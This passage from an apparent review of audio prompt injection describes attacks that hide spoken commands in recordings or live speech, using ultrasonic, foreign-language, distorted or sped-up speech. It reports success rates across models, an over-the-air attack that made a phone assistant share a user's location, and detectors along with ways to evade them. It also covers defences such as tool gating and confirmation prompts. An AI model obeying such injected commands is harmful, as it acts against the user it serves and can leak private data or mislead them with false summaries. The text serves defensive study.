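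They also adapted *WaveGuard*, which compares a model's output before and after simple changes to the audio, such as filtering and resampling. Its AUC stayed below 0.6, little better than guessing. Hiding some of the audio tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But when the detection threshold was set to make the rates of missed attacks and false alarms equal, both were still between 21% and 36%. The attack was not designed to evade any of these defences, so their failure is stronger evidence about how well they work than a success would have been.

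Only a detector that monitors the model's attention weights did well. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Detection fell to 69% when the attacker knew about the detector and steered attention less strongly, which lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which developers who use the model through an API normally don't have.

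### Commands laid over live speech

AudioHijack needs a recording that the attacker can alter in advance. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues studied an attacker who knows nothing about the model and plays a command while the user is talking to the agent. Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, has 2,160 attack recordings in eight scenarios, and they tested 11 models that accept audio, with simulated tools.

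The injected command is ordinary speech made hard for people to hear or follow by moving it to very high frequencies, distorting it, speeding it up, or using a dialect or foreign language. This requires no gradient descent or masking threshold. The user's own voice helps cover the command, and the command's wording suggests a change of task.

On average, the models followed the injected command in 49% of trials. Commands on an ultrasonic carrier, as in *DolphinAttack*, worked 82% of the time and foreign-language commands 72%, but whispered ones only 6%. The benchmark team fed the mixed sound to the models as files, so these results leave out most of the effects of a real room and microphone.

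Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible model, at 69%, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. Flash-Lite's lower rate may reflect trouble understanding commands rather than greater safety, since it completed only 42% of ordinary requests without any attack, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more sensitive to injected speech. This roughly holds across the 11 models, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests and followed injected commands only 45% of the time. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) also reports that models that follow instructions better tend to be less resistant to injected speech, while those with better safety training tend to be more resistant.

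The attack often kept agents from doing what the user had asked. Even Gemini 3 Pro completed only 41% of users' requests under attack, and when the injected command covered more than three quarters of the user's speech, completion often fell below 20%. When an agent ignores a request, the user has at least a hint that something went wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tested the attack over the air. The average success rate was 69% with the source half a metre away and pointing at the device, and 28% when the sound came from the side. A foreign-language command worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance (2 to 5 metres), though this is a very small sample. They also made the Doubao assistant on a commercial phone share the user's live location with another phone. They reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams but do not say that either has confirmed or fixed the problem.

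Twenty volunteers from the laboratory used the Doubao phone without knowing when an attack would come. They rarely noticed the inaudible commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of them. They often noticed the distorted commands. When commands were in dialects or foreign languages, they tended to hear a voice but not understand it. The study's claim of "high stealth" therefore fits the inaudible attacks best. For the others, the claim holds only where strange noises or a passing stranger's voice would not stand out.

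The team's own defence separates the mixture into individual voices, checks whether they belong to the same speaker, and blocks the request if the extra voice contains something like a command. It worked better than warnings in the prompt:

| Injected command | Followed without defence | Followed with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Short pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
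| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Sped up | 42.3% | 20.4% |

False alarms occurred on 1.5% or less of ordinary requests in streets, buses, stations and parks, but on 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could defeat the comparison by replaying or cloning the user's voice. The comparison should also miss AudioHijack, which adds no second voice.

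### Safeguards outside the model

Because the model can't reliably recognize an injected instruction, it is safer to limit what a fooled model can do. The most direct way is to treat audio as data, so that when a user types a request to summarize a recording, nothing in the recording can start an action. Ordinary program code has to enforce this rule, for instance by disabling email and downloads while the agent works on a file from outside. Chen and colleagues' test of warnings showed that stating the rule in a prompt is not enough.

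Giving the recording to a separate model without tools helps only if the system also treats that model's summary as untrusted. The agents in *You Are the Trigger* received only text and still made the transfers. Separating trusted from untrusted input is also harder in a voice conversation, where the user's instructions arrive through the same microphone as other sounds in the room.

An agent that needs some tools can still have its access to others restricted. The calendar attack required both the calendar and the email account, so an agent with access to only one could not have completed it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, describes a gate between the model and its tools that allows each proposed action, sends it for review or blocks it. The gate evaluates the action and its context, so it should work whether the instruction came from an email or a song.

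Users should be asked to confirm consequential actions. Voxtral Mini's tendency to ask for confirmation made the email attack less successful, but relying on the model to ask is a weak safeguard because the attack targets that same model. The surrounding program should ask instead, and it should state the exact action, including the recipient and what the agent is about to send. As with voice assistants, a tap on a screen is safer than a spoken yes. Liu and colleagues suggest asking whenever their detector detects a second voice. In a meeting, that would interrupt more than a third of ordinary requests, and people who see the same question all day stop reading it.

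Showing the user what the system understood is easy in a chain, which already has a transcript. With an audio-language model, a separate recognizer could produce one, but an alteration made for the model may not affect the recognizer, so the transcript would look normal. Comparing the transcript with the proposed action is more useful than showing it alone, since a podcast about gardening gives an agent no good reason to send an email. Showing the model's reply before any tool runs is also useful, because AudioHijack works by planting text in that reply.

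Developers have few ways to measure how well such safeguards work for sound. *LivePI* lists emails, group chats, web pages, files and code repositories among the places where injected content arrives, but not recordings. *AudioAgentSecurity* covers sound, and it counts completed requests as well as successful attacks to avoid rewarding an agent that refuses everything. However, it uses a language model as judge, which Liu and colleagues admit can introduce bias. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that many benchmarks use fixed attack texts and check only for particular strings or final states, so indiscriminate refusals can make a defence look better than it is. It recommends examining the agent's whole sequence of actions.

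Even if its tools are restricted, a hijacked agent can give a false summary or show a malicious link, which a user who trusts the agent may click. An application can refuse to display links that the user's request gave no reason to expect, but a false summary is much harder to catch unless somebody listens to the recording or compares the summary with an independent transcript.
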